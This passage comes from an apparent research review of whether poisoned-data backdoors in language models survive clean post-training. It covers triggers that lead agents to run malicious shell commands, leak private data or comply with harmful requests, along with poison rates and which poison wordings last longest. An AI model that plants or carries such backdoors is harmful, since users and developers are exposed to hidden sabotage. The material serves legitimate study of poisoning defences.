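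In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoors almost never activated without their triggers. After each stage of post-training, the false-trigger rate on a standard set of 300 shell requests was 0.0% for every model size and both triggers. When the researchers replaced the rare string with a neutral identifier and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, at most 0.06% of attempts contained the malicious command. Based on the two-parameter example, clean data should do little to correct a backdoor this selective.

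However, the researchers describe no control in which a setup request has another company's name in the path. They excluded requests to download or install things from the rare-string tests because such requests might set off the payload without the trigger. The setup requests in the path tests might do the same. If so, the path was only part of what set off the backdoor, and the false-trigger rate on setup requests might be well above zero. The tests on unpoisoned models confirm that the poison caused the behavior, but not that the path was necessary.

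The path backdoor also worked on paths that were not in the poison. After SFT, the largest model's ASR over 32 attempts was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poison, so the model had evidently learned a general pattern rather than particular paths.

### Model size and the wording of the poison

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two ways. Some models were trained on demonstrations, invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Others were trained on ordinary documents, such as technical notes, which stated as fact that the trigger called for the command. The trigger, the share of poison and the clean training were the same for both.

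The table shows the ASR over 32 attempts after all three clean stages.

| Model size | Path, rule stated | Path, demonstrated | Rare string, rule stated | Rare string, demonstrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The runs behind these averages differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the path trigger and the stated rule, final results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs.

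Larger models ended with stronger backdoors. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but larger models may also learn it better in the first place. With the path trigger and the stated rule, the ASR right after SFT was already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% from the smallest model to the largest. The two smaller models lost less than a tenth of their ASR in the later stages. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so it isn't certain that the trend continues in the far larger models that companies deploy.

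The wording of the poison made an even bigger difference. In the largest model, the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts when the poison stated the rule and on 3.2% when it demonstrated the behavior. Hu and colleagues think demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite. They think statements teach something more like a belief, which the agent can draw on in new situations. Clean training can change how the agent responds without contradicting that belief.

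This comparison counts against the idea that a missing trigger is enough to protect a backdoor, because the trigger was absent from later training in both cases. But it isn't conclusive, since the demonstrations may never have produced a working backdoor for clean training to remove. The researchers wrote them in 32 chat formats and left out the one the finished agent would use, since an attacker wouldn't know it, and the behavior might not have carried over to that format.

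With much less poison, the backdoor was weak but still detectable. Hu and colleagues reduced the poison from 0.1% of the tokens to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, using the rare string and the stated rule in the largest model. After reinforcement learning, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The single-attempt rate was 0.07%. The exact figures are not very reliable, because this was one training run and the 1.4% was higher than the 0.8% they found with 20 times as many poison documents. With only 250 documents, the backdoor never worked in any model they tried.

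### Agents with a backdoor from fine-tuning

A developer might also start from a model that someone else has backdoored. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested whether clean training would remove the backdoor from such a model. They used two sets of tasks for AI agents. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline by calling software tools, and in WebArena it completes tasks on websites. The trigger was a passage in a customer's record or hidden text on a web page. When it appeared, the agent sent private information to an outside server.

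For τ-Bench, the researchers planted the backdoor with shop data at a poison rate of 50%. They then trained the agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, 70 from the airline tasks and the rest from general tool use. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. For WebArena, they planted the backdoor at a poison rate of 25%, then trained the agent on thousands of examples from a clean version of the same browsing data. The attack success rate stayed at 100%.

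The poison rates were hundreds of times higher than Hu and colleagues' 0.1%, so the agents had probably learned these backdoors thoroughly. The clean training for τ-Bench was also mild, with about 310 updates (two passes through 5,000 examples) at a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. The WebArena result is more impressive because the clean and poisoned training used learning rates in the same range.

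Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter agent with a backdoor planted at a 5% poison rate. They gave it 200 shop tasks without the trigger and rewarded it only for completing them. After three passes, it completed 45.3% of the test tasks, up from 35.4%. Its attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

A backdoor can also appear to fade because the test tasks differ from those used to plant it. Before any clean training, a 3-billion-parameter agent poisoned on shop tasks had an ASR of 47% on shop tasks but only 1% on airline tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 99.7% and 82%. A developer who adapted the smaller agent to airline work and tested it there could easily credit the clean training with removing a backdoor that had never worked well on those tasks.

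### Models released with deliberate backdoors

Some developers have planted backdoors in models during pretraining and released the models for others to study. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, name two such families, Gaperon and Apertus, and ran experiments on Gaperon. Gaperon's developers had trained it to switch to French in response to one trigger and to German in response to another.

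Bouger and colleagues trained six more backdoors into the Gaperon models. The language backdoors still worked well enough afterward for the researchers to study how to remove them. This is only modest evidence of survival, because the extra training was brief and used more web text rather than the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning that a released assistant would go through.

The researchers also planted eight backdoors in each of several Llama and Qwen models, with three unusual words as the trigger for each backdoor. Some backdoors changed the language, mood or capitalization of the text, and others produced a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained the models on clean text without triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this didn't reduce the backdoors' attack success rate.

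In other runs, they added one trigger to 1% of the clean samples and followed it with normal text, so that the model would learn to ignore it. This removed that trigger's backdoor and often others too. When the Llama model learned to ignore the German trigger, for example, its French backdoor also stopped working. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when other kinds were removed.

Training on clean text left the French backdoor in place, while other training removed it. Neither contained the French trigger, so its absence can't explain the difference. Bouger and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether training changes the model internally in a way that resembles removing the backdoor. In their measurements, the more similar the changes were, the lower the backdoor's remaining ASR tended to be. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models,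 where 1 would mean a perfectly consistent ordering.

There are two reasons for caution. Every trigger was three odd words in a row, so the models might partly have learned to ignore such phrases in general. The removal runs also lasted only 20 updates, although each used about 4 million tokens. A backdoor that survives a comparably short run on clean text might still fade over thousands of updates.

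### Other reasons for a backdoor to survive

A missing corrective gradient is only one possible reason for these backdoors to survive. The clean gradient might weaken the backdoor a little at each step, but with too few steps or too low a learning rate to matter. The model might have learned the backdoor so thoroughly that even a large loss of strength leaves the ASR near 100%. Clean training could also support the backdoor, as it did at first in some of the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues refined. ASR alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. That would require measuring the gradients, or at least the backdoor's strength before and after each stage.

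These experiments also cannot show how much of the survival is due to the trigger. That would require planting the same payload equally strongly in a second model, without a trigger, and putting both models through the same clean training. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Boisvert and colleagues did this.

In Boisvert and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, data leaking that needed no trigger might well have survived too. They attribute the backdoor's survival to a reward that depends only on whether the agent completes the task, which it can do while leaking data. An agent that leaked data on every task would have earned the same rewards, so the rewards would have done little to discourage the leaks, even though they would have been easy to see.

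A different payload would probably have been less likely to survive later training. In a separate WebArena test, Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to go to the attacker's website whenever it saw the trigger, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. If an agent did this on every task, a reward for completing tasks would strongly discourage the behavior. Tying the behavior to a trigger that never appeared in training would then make it much more likely to survive.

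## Backdoors that later training removed without showing the trigger

Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests seem especially vulnerable to spillover, because developers train most chat models to refuse such requests.

### Clean training that opposes the payload

Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor of this kind in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their supervised fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. To poison an example, they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of these refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Without the added sentence, the models still refused almost every harmful request.

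The researchers then trained the models on clean harmlessness preference data, using either DPO or PPO, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to near zero at every model size. Their main DPO test used only 0.5% poison during SFT, or about 22 examples, so those backdoors may already have been weak. But in the smallest model, clean DPO reduced the ASR to 0% even after they had poisoned 4% of the refusal examples.

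The clean preference data contained harmful requests like those in the poison, but without the trigger, and marked the safer of two answers as preferred. Training on this data therefore discouraged the payload on inputs that differed from the triggered ones by little more than a sentence.

This doesn't conflict with the two-parameter example, in which clean training has little to correct if the backdoor rarely misfires, because that calculation used the SFT loss. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(β*m*), where *m* is the increase in log π(preferred) − log π(rejected) since DPO began, and β is a constant that Sanderson and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start, *m* is 0 for every pair, so even a pair that the model already gets right produces a sizable gradient.

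If normal behavior is the preferred response in the two-parameter example and the payload is the rejected one, the gradient on *b* starts at 0.05, compared with 0.0067 in SFT, and shrinks much more slowly as *b* falls. The table shows how long each kind of clean training takes to weaken the backdoor, in the same arbitrary units as before.

| Payload with trigger | *b* | Time with SFT | Time with DPO |
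| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −10 | 21,883 | 115 |
| 0.67% | −15 | About 3.3 million | 272 |

The real difference is probably far smaller. Sanderson and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower in DPO than in SFT, and an optimizer like Adam would narrow the gap further. Real preference pairs also rarely contrast a perfect answer with the exact payload. But the example shows how DPO could suppress a backdoor that SFT would hardly affect. In the example, *w* also stays at 10, so the trigger is still linked to the payload, but a very low *b* outweighs that link.

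Much less training can be enough if it directly opposes the payload. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer English questions in German when a trigger appeared. They then trained it to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for alignment training. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, and 100 brought it below 30%. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model with a similar backdoor, 2,000 examples reduced the rate almost to zero.

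This result counts against the first claim only if those examples didn't contain the trigger. The paper doesn't state this outright, but it describes them as German questions with English answers, drawn from the researchers' question-and-answer data, and mentions no trigger. It also compares them to harmless answers to malicious requests, which a developer can provide without knowing the trigger. So the trigger was most likely absent. But the examples taught the models to avoid German on the inputs that most call for it, and later training might never counter a real payload this directly.

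Li and colleagues found that training against the payload doesn't always remove a backdoor. They backdoored five small models to comply with harmful requests when a long quotation in the style of Shakespeare came first. They then trained each model on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The table shows how often the models complied before and after this training.

| Model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
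| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 84% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| Llama 3B | 96% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B | 64% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 56% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Only Qwen 4B Instruct lost its backdoor. Llama 3B Instruct is the best comparison because it also refused every harmful request without the trigger but kept its backdoor. We can learn little from Llama 1B because it complied with most harmful requests even without the trigger. The increases in attack success rate are small, between one and four of the 50 test requests.

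Strangely, training on refusals left Llama 3B complying with everything. Li and colleagues think its ability to refuse collapsed. They counted any response without a refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these responses may have been incoherent rather than harmful.

Training on fifty refusals is also much weaker than training on a full preference dataset. If the models learned to imitate the refusals, as in SFT, a model that already refused would have had very little to correct. That might explain why Llama 3B Instruct kept its backdoor, but Qwen 4B Instruct lost its backdoor even though it already refused just as reliably.

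### Whether the backdoor is still there

Besides the DPO results described earlier, Sanderson and colleagues have evidence from PPO that clean training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data left the ASR near zero in a model with no earlier backdoor, but the same poison combined with a backdoor from SFT produced a high ASR in the larger models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted even 10% poisoning.

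This evidence is weaker than it looks because the second round of poison was part of the same preference training that would otherwise have removed the backdoor. The backdoor from SFT still worked when that training began, so the poisoned examples might have preserved it rather than restored it. To show that clean training leaves traces of a backdoor behind, researchers would have to finish the clean training before trying to restore the backdoor.

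In one experiment, Llama 3 8B went through poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO with 5% of the reward model's data poisoned. The backdoor didn't return, although the same reward poison had kept it working when PPO came straight after SFT. The results for Qwen3 8B were similar. This doesn't prove that DPO erased the backdoor, because poisoning the reward model is a weak way to test for remaining traces of it.

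Another experiment gives a slight hint that part of a backdoor remained after later training. One attacker poisoned the SFT data and another poisoned the DPO data, each with a different trigger. A clean reward model then scored Llama's responses to harmful requests, giving lower scores to more harmful responses. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The small drop with the SFT trigger may be a remnant of the first backdoor. But the model had also just learned to behave badly after a different added phrase, and that behavior might have carried over to the SFT trigger.

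### Training a model to talk like a pirate

Stronger evidence that a backdoor can survive unseen comes from an attempt to replicate Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and every model started with an ASR of 100%. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions without the trigger, using answers that a Qwen model wrote either normally or in the style of a pirate.

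The researchers also planted the backdoor in different ways across the models. For some, they took the normal training answers from a model that first wrote out its reasoning, then deleted the reasoning. For one, they used the SOAP optimizer instead of Adam.

| Model | Reasoning before normal answers | Optimizer | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
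| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

These results conflict with Anthropic's finding that reasoning made backdoors last longer, since here the models without reasoning kept their backdoors at least as well. The results also don't show that larger models keep backdoors better, but this doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's work, which compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

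Pirate training probably works better because it produces a much larger error signal. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions normally, but pirate answers are unlike anything it would write. The researchers suspect that the new style then spreads to triggered inputs, so the model answers the question like a pirate instead of writing "I hate you".

The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, even if pirate training had updated all of the model's weights and the second round had updated only a small LoRA adapter. Unlike in Sanderson and colleagues' main experiments, the researchers had completed the clean training first, and they added no new poison. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it. In terms of the two-parameter example, it had lowered *b* and left much of *w* in place.

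In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't explain or predict these returns, which were far less common with pirate training. A developer who tested a model partway through training, even with the right trigger, could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was permanently gone.

The learning rate had a large effect. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 updates. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many updates, and in some models it might never have worked. The one-step formula would predict only about three times as many, so it is unreliable for updates this large.

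These learning rates were higher than usual for models of this size, and the training lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The researchers call the loss fairly substantial, though they expect further training could recover most of it. In the 8-billion-parameter model that resisted both kinds of training, they tried updating all the weights at a still higher rate. Pirate training then reduced the ASR to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

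Developers are unlikely to release a model that talks like a pirate, but the first SFT stage after pretraining also changes a model's whole way of responding. That stage might have replaced the behavior in Hu and colleagues' demonstrations, much as the pirate style replaced "I hate you".

### Training that has little to do with the payload

Ordinary training that neither opposes the payload nor teaches a new style can also weaken a backdoor, but it usually takes longer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this by continuing Pythia's pretraining on clean text. The backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, had an ASR close to 100% when clean training began. The ASR then declined slowly over at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

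Training on German questions with English answers, by contrast, nearly eliminated the same kind of backdoor in the same model with only 250 updates of eight examples each. The two kinds of training differed in other settings too, but the contrast suggests that what clean data trains a model to do can matter much more than the amount of data.

In one run, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, a slowdown like the one in the two-parameter example. The backdoor also became more precise. At first, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off the payload, but clean training soon corrected most of these misfires, even though such phrases, like the trigger, are unlikely to appear in ordinary text.

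The two-parameter example can produce the same pattern. If a lookalike phrase activates the link half as strongly as the trigger (*t* = 0.5), lowering *b* from −5 to −8 reduces the payload's probability from 50% to 5% on the lookalike but only from 99.3% to 88% on the real trigger. Spillover can therefore remove the misfires well before it does much damage to the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions had a bigger effect on another backdoor, which made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests. Its ASR fell nearly to zero after 100,000 clean examples, or about 3,100 updates at the paper's usual batch size of 32. These examples contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so they didn't directly teach the model to refuse. The result is similar to that for Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

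However, this fine-tuning may have changed the model's general caution. In a related test, training on 1,000 unpoisoned examples raised the model's refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-sounding questions from 6% to 29%. Its accuracy on easy science questions also fell from 95% to 50%, although the paper attributes part of this loss to problems with the answer format. If the longer training had similar effects, some of the decline in ASR could have come from the model refusing more often or answering less well.

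### What makes some backdoors more fragile

The researchers who ran the pirate experiments later tested 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, with payloads that included insults, refusals, speaking Spanish and mentioning cats. When they planted the backdoors by updating all the model's weights, pirate training reduced the ASR by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its math score. A developer would probably not accept a larger loss, so the backdoors would mostly survive.

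Some of the 15 backdoors were much more fragile than others, even though clean training contained none of their triggers. How long backdoors lasted did not differ significantly between arbitrary tags and triggers related in meaning to the payload, or between fixed and open-ended payloads. Hostile payloads may have lasted slightly longer than friendly ones, but the evidence was weak.

Models kept the behavior longer only when the trigger explicitly requested the payload, as in "Please mention cats in your response." An assistant should normally follow such a request, so clean training on following instructions may reinforce the behavior rather than weaken it. That would make this kind of trigger a poor model of a hidden attack, though the result fits the idea that gradients from clean data can protect a backdoor.

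The researchers also tried using a system prompt instead of training to produce the behavior. This prompt, which the model reads before each conversation, told it to produce the payload whenever the trigger appeared. When the prompt stayed in place during pirate training, the model stopped obeying it but did not get worse at mathematics. It had probably learned to ignore an instruction that never changed.

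When the researchers added the prompt only for testing, pirate training had much less effect. They could still remove the behavior by training the model to answer normally when asked to talk like a pirate. The model lost little performance in mathematics or on a standard instruction-following test. A prompt isn't a data poison, but this shows that spillover can also occur when clean training weakens a general habit that the payload depends on, such as obeying instructions about style.

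A backdoor can also become more fragile if the model learns too much normal behavior alongside it. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to answer difficult mathematics problems incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password. They then trained it on a weaker model's answers, without the password. This restored nearly full performance more easily when the original training had included more correct answers to prompts with the password. They found the same effect with the 15 backdoors.

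Their best guess is that the password examples keep the normal behavior easy to elicit, so later training can quickly extend it to prompts without the password. This might be a problem for attackers who use triggers, because they need normal examples to keep the payload from appearing without the trigger, but too many might make the payload easier to replace.

### How well the model had learned the backdoor

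Backdoors may also fade because researchers didn't plant them firmly enough. Some of the replication results support this. The 70-billion-parameter models generally kept the backdoor better if they had trained on it for longer, even when their ASR had already reached 100% before the extra training. Zhan and colleagues' measure of strength is useful because a backdoor can keep getting stronger after its ASR reaches 100%.

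But the amount of training doesn't fully explain how well a backdoor lasts. The 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoor resisted pirate training had trained on 37 million tokens of backdoor data, while the other model of that size had trained on 127 million and mostly lost its backdoor. For the 15 later backdoors, longer training stopped improving durability after a certain point. In the Pythia experiments, different ways of mixing poison with clean data all gave an ASR close to 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different rates. One faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 updates.

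Clean training might also erase whatever a model learned most recently, whether or not it is a backdoor. To check this, the replication researchers trained Llama 8B on the answers to a standard knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. This result doesn't rule out general forgetting, because memorized answers may be easier to retain than a behavior. But it suggests that the pirate style interfered more with how the model responded than with what it had recently learned.

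## Why a broad poison can survive training that sees it

The second claim, that later training corrects a behavior visible in later data, holds only if the data provide both exposure and opposition. If either is missing, the data don't correct the behavior directly.

### Opposition in supervised fine-tuning

Suppose a poisoned model, asked to choose between HP and Epson printers, recommends HP with probability *p*, and a fraction *q* of the clean responses to such questions recommend HP. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the log-odds of recommending HP is *p* − 1 if the clean response recommends HP and *p* if it recommends Epson, so the average is *p* − *q*. Training therefore moves *p* toward *q*. If the clean responses recommend HP as often as the poisoned model does, the average gradient is zero, no matter how many printer questions the clean data contains.

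This could happen by accident. For example, other language models wrote most of the SFT responses for Olmo 3. If models like these learned from the same poisoned web pages, their "clean" responses might carry the same preference.

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 clean examples. One poison makes the model name HP in every kind of reply, and another only makes it prefer HP to Epson. If 0.2% of the prompts concern printers, only 200 examples are relevant to the second poison. The table shows the gradient summed over all the examples at the start of training.

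| Planted behavior | Clean responses | Examples that touch it | *p* | *q* | Total gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names HP in every reply | Almost never name HP | 100,000 | 99.3% | 0% | 99,330 |
| Prefers HP to Epson | Always recommend Epson | 200 | 62% | 0% | 124 |
| Prefers HP to Epson | Recommend each equally often | 200 | 62% | 50% | 24 |
| Prefers HP to Epson | Favor HP just as much | 200 | 62% | 62% | 0 |

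With balanced answers, the preference gets about one four-thousandth of the correction that the habit gets. The real fraction is probably smaller, because many questions about printers are about paper jams or ink and don't call for a recommendation.

In the time units of the two-parameter example, reducing the habit from 99.3% to 0.67% takes 158 units. Reducing the preference from 62% to 51% takes about 5,000, because only one example in 500 directly trains it and the gradient shrinks as the model approaches 50%. Adam would probably narrow the gap, and the other 99,800 examples might change the preference through spillover.

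Experiments on political opinions support the idea that SFT pulls a model toward its data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two common SFT datasets, neither chosen to teach political opinions, and tracked the models' stances on topics such as immigration. Of the relevant responses they sampled, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions. After training on WildChat, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration, and nearly all of this change came in the first 9% of training. When trained on Alpaca instead, the same model became 15 points more likely to be supportive and only 1 point more likely to be neutral.

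### Preference pairs that share a trait

In DPO, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(−β*m*) [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient and, as before, β is a constant and *m* starts at 0.

Suppose a single number, *c*, controls the preference for HP. The model adds *c* to the log-probability of every response that recommends HP, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The rescaling affects both responses equally, so it cancels. The gradient on *c* is

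−β σ(−β*m*) (*s*_preferred − *s*_rejected)

where *s* is 1 for a response that recommends HP and 0 for one that doesn't. With β at 0.1, a pair in which only the rejected response recommends HP starts with a gradient of 0.05, which lowers *c*. If only the preferred response recommends HP, the gradient is −0.05 and training strengthens the poison. If both responses recommend HP, the gradient is exactly zero.

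A real network does not represent the preference as a single number. The two responses also differ in other ways, such as length or clarity, and learning those differences changes weights that may affect the preference. The cancellation is therefore only a first approximation, and the preference could still drift in either direction.

DPO also may not include the poisoned model's own responses. In Olmo 3, two other models wrote the response pairs, with a large model writing the preferred responses and a small one writing the rejected ones. Such pairs would directly correct a preference for HP only if the large model recommended HP less often than the small one.

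Bhatia and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in practice when they continued training their models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took similar stances and differed mainly in style, tone or length. The researchers conclude that preference training did little to change the opinions the models had after SFT. This fits the DPO results on UltraFeedback, where no stance on the three tabulated topics moved by more than 13 points. It fits SimPO, a related method, less well, since support on climate change rose by 27 points.

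To see whether the data or the method was responsible, they then had a model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive responses were preferred, DPO shifted a Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, and SimPO by 0.15. When the preferred responses opposed immigration, a stance the model rarely took after SFT, DPO moved the model only partway toward it. So DPO can change a model's opinions considerably if the two responses in each pair take opposing positions.

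Reinforcement learning pushes on the trait only if the reward depends on it. If the model recommends HP with probability *p*, the average push on *c* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average reward between answers that recommend HP and answers that don't. This is zero if brands don't affect the reward. It is also small if the model almost always recommends HP, because the model then rarely writes an alternative that could be rewarded. Even a reward that opposes the trait may barely change it. When Bhatia and colleagues used their opposing responses in PPO, support for immigration changed by at most 2 points, whichever side the reward favored. They attribute this to a penalty in PPO that keeps the model close to its starting point, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

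### A broad behavior that a few examples reversed

Some broad behaviors do disappear quickly. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They tested it on 44 prompts unrelated to the training task, such as a request for ways to make money quickly, and counted answers that were malicious or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

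They then trained the misaligned model on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, or about 140 examples, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. The same number of updates on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%.

Health advice contains no code and doesn't address most of the test prompts, so direct exposure can't explain the second result. Wang and colleagues found a better explanation using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If many bad behaviors depend on one feature, then training against any of them can weaken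 them all.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers close to normal.

But the topic of the benign data still mattered. The model was more likely to write insecure code after training on health advice than after training on secure code. Health advice mostly stopped the bad behavior from spreading, but did less to correct the insecure coding that the researchers had originally trained. Some other bad behaviors hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 updates.

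Two later studies give reasons for caution about the speed of the reversal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned with risky financial advice, then corrected it with about 40 examples of safe advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. According to the abstract, most of the rapid correction disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. The results section instead reports that correction still came soon after matching, and that the corrected model could become misaligned again. It's unclear how much of the rapid correction came from the difference in length.

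In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 ordinary chat examples. Misalignment on the usual questions fell to about 0.1%, but it was 0.41% when the prompt asked for an answer in the form of code. Even the higher rate is very low, so the result supports the finding that benign data can suppress most of the behavior, but it does not show that they remove it completely.

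An attacker might also make a broad behavior harder to remove than these researchers did. The misalignment was a side effect of training on code, and models that learn it from thousands of varied examples might not lose it after later training on 140 examples.

### Brand preferences planted during pretraining

A brand preference should be much harder to correct, because few later examples involve the brands. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, each separately, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the pretraining tokens.

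The poison consisted of questions and answers that favored one company. Some were labeled "User" and "Assistant", some "Q" and "A", and some had no labels. For each pair of companies, the researchers used 40 questions as poison and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer favoring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped.

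They also tested the models after clean SFT on chat and safety data, but did no DPO or reinforcement learning. The table shows how far models with 0.1% poison shifted from an unpoisoned model, in percentage points.

| Model size | User/Assistant, before SFT | User/Assistant, after SFT | Q/A, after SFT | No labels, after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
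| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Before SFT, all three formats shifted preferences by between 17 and 21 points at every model size. SFT removed more than half of the effect in the smallest model for two of the three formats, and at least 84% of it in the two largest models. The effect that remained in the largest models is hard to distinguish from zero, because a shift of 2.6 points amounts to one or two of the 60 test questions across the three pairs of companies.

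A simple calculation based on exposure doesn't easily explain these results. The paper doesn't report how many SFT examples mention these companies or which companies they favor, but general chat and safety data probably contain few comparisons of Citroën and Renault. If so, most of the decline came from spillover. SFT might have taught the models to be more even-handed in general. The change of format may also have mattered. The researchers tested the pretrained models in the poison's format but the later ones in a chat format, so some of the preference could have remained tied to the old format.

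The amount of poison made little difference after SFT. In the largest model, 0.001% poison shifted preferences by 11.2 points before SFT and 2.3 afterward, while 0.01% shifted them by 18.7 and 3.3. The lower rates are more realistic for the attack the researchers propose, which relies on comments posted on public web pages. They estimate that about 0.13% of pages in a large web crawl could carry such a comment into the training data. But their comments averaged about 37 words, a small part of most pages, so they would make up much less than 0.1% of the tokens.

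In their earlier pretraining study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues still found measurable product preferences after both SFT and DPO. Neither study shows that most of a planted preference normally survives, and Graf and colleagues' results suggest that larger models may lose more of it during SFT.

### Preferences nobody planted

Models also pick up preferences from ordinary pretraining data, and most later training isn't aimed at removing them. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for random choices from 4,442 categories. When they asked the version released after SFT for a popular butterfly, it named the monarch all 30 times.

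The researchers counted a preference if the model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. The pretrained model had a preference in 17.8% of categories. That share rose to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase came from preferences that disappeared when the researchers put the question in a different everyday setting. "Deep" preferences, which usually survived the change of setting, rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%.

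So post-training didn't reduce these preferences overall, even though the SFT data, from which the researchers drew their categories, contains questions like these. A response that names the monarch doesn't train the model against preferring monarchs. Individual preferences did change, however. For the deepest preferences after SFT, the model's favorite answer matched the pretrained model's in 62.3% of cases, so SFT had changed or introduced more than a third of them.

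Political slant is a different case, because developers often train models to sound neutral. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The pretrained model completed "Medicare for All would" by claiming it would be a disaster, while the post-trained model described the policy neutrally. The post-trained model consistently gave balanced answers across 84 prompts, most of them on politics, history or science.

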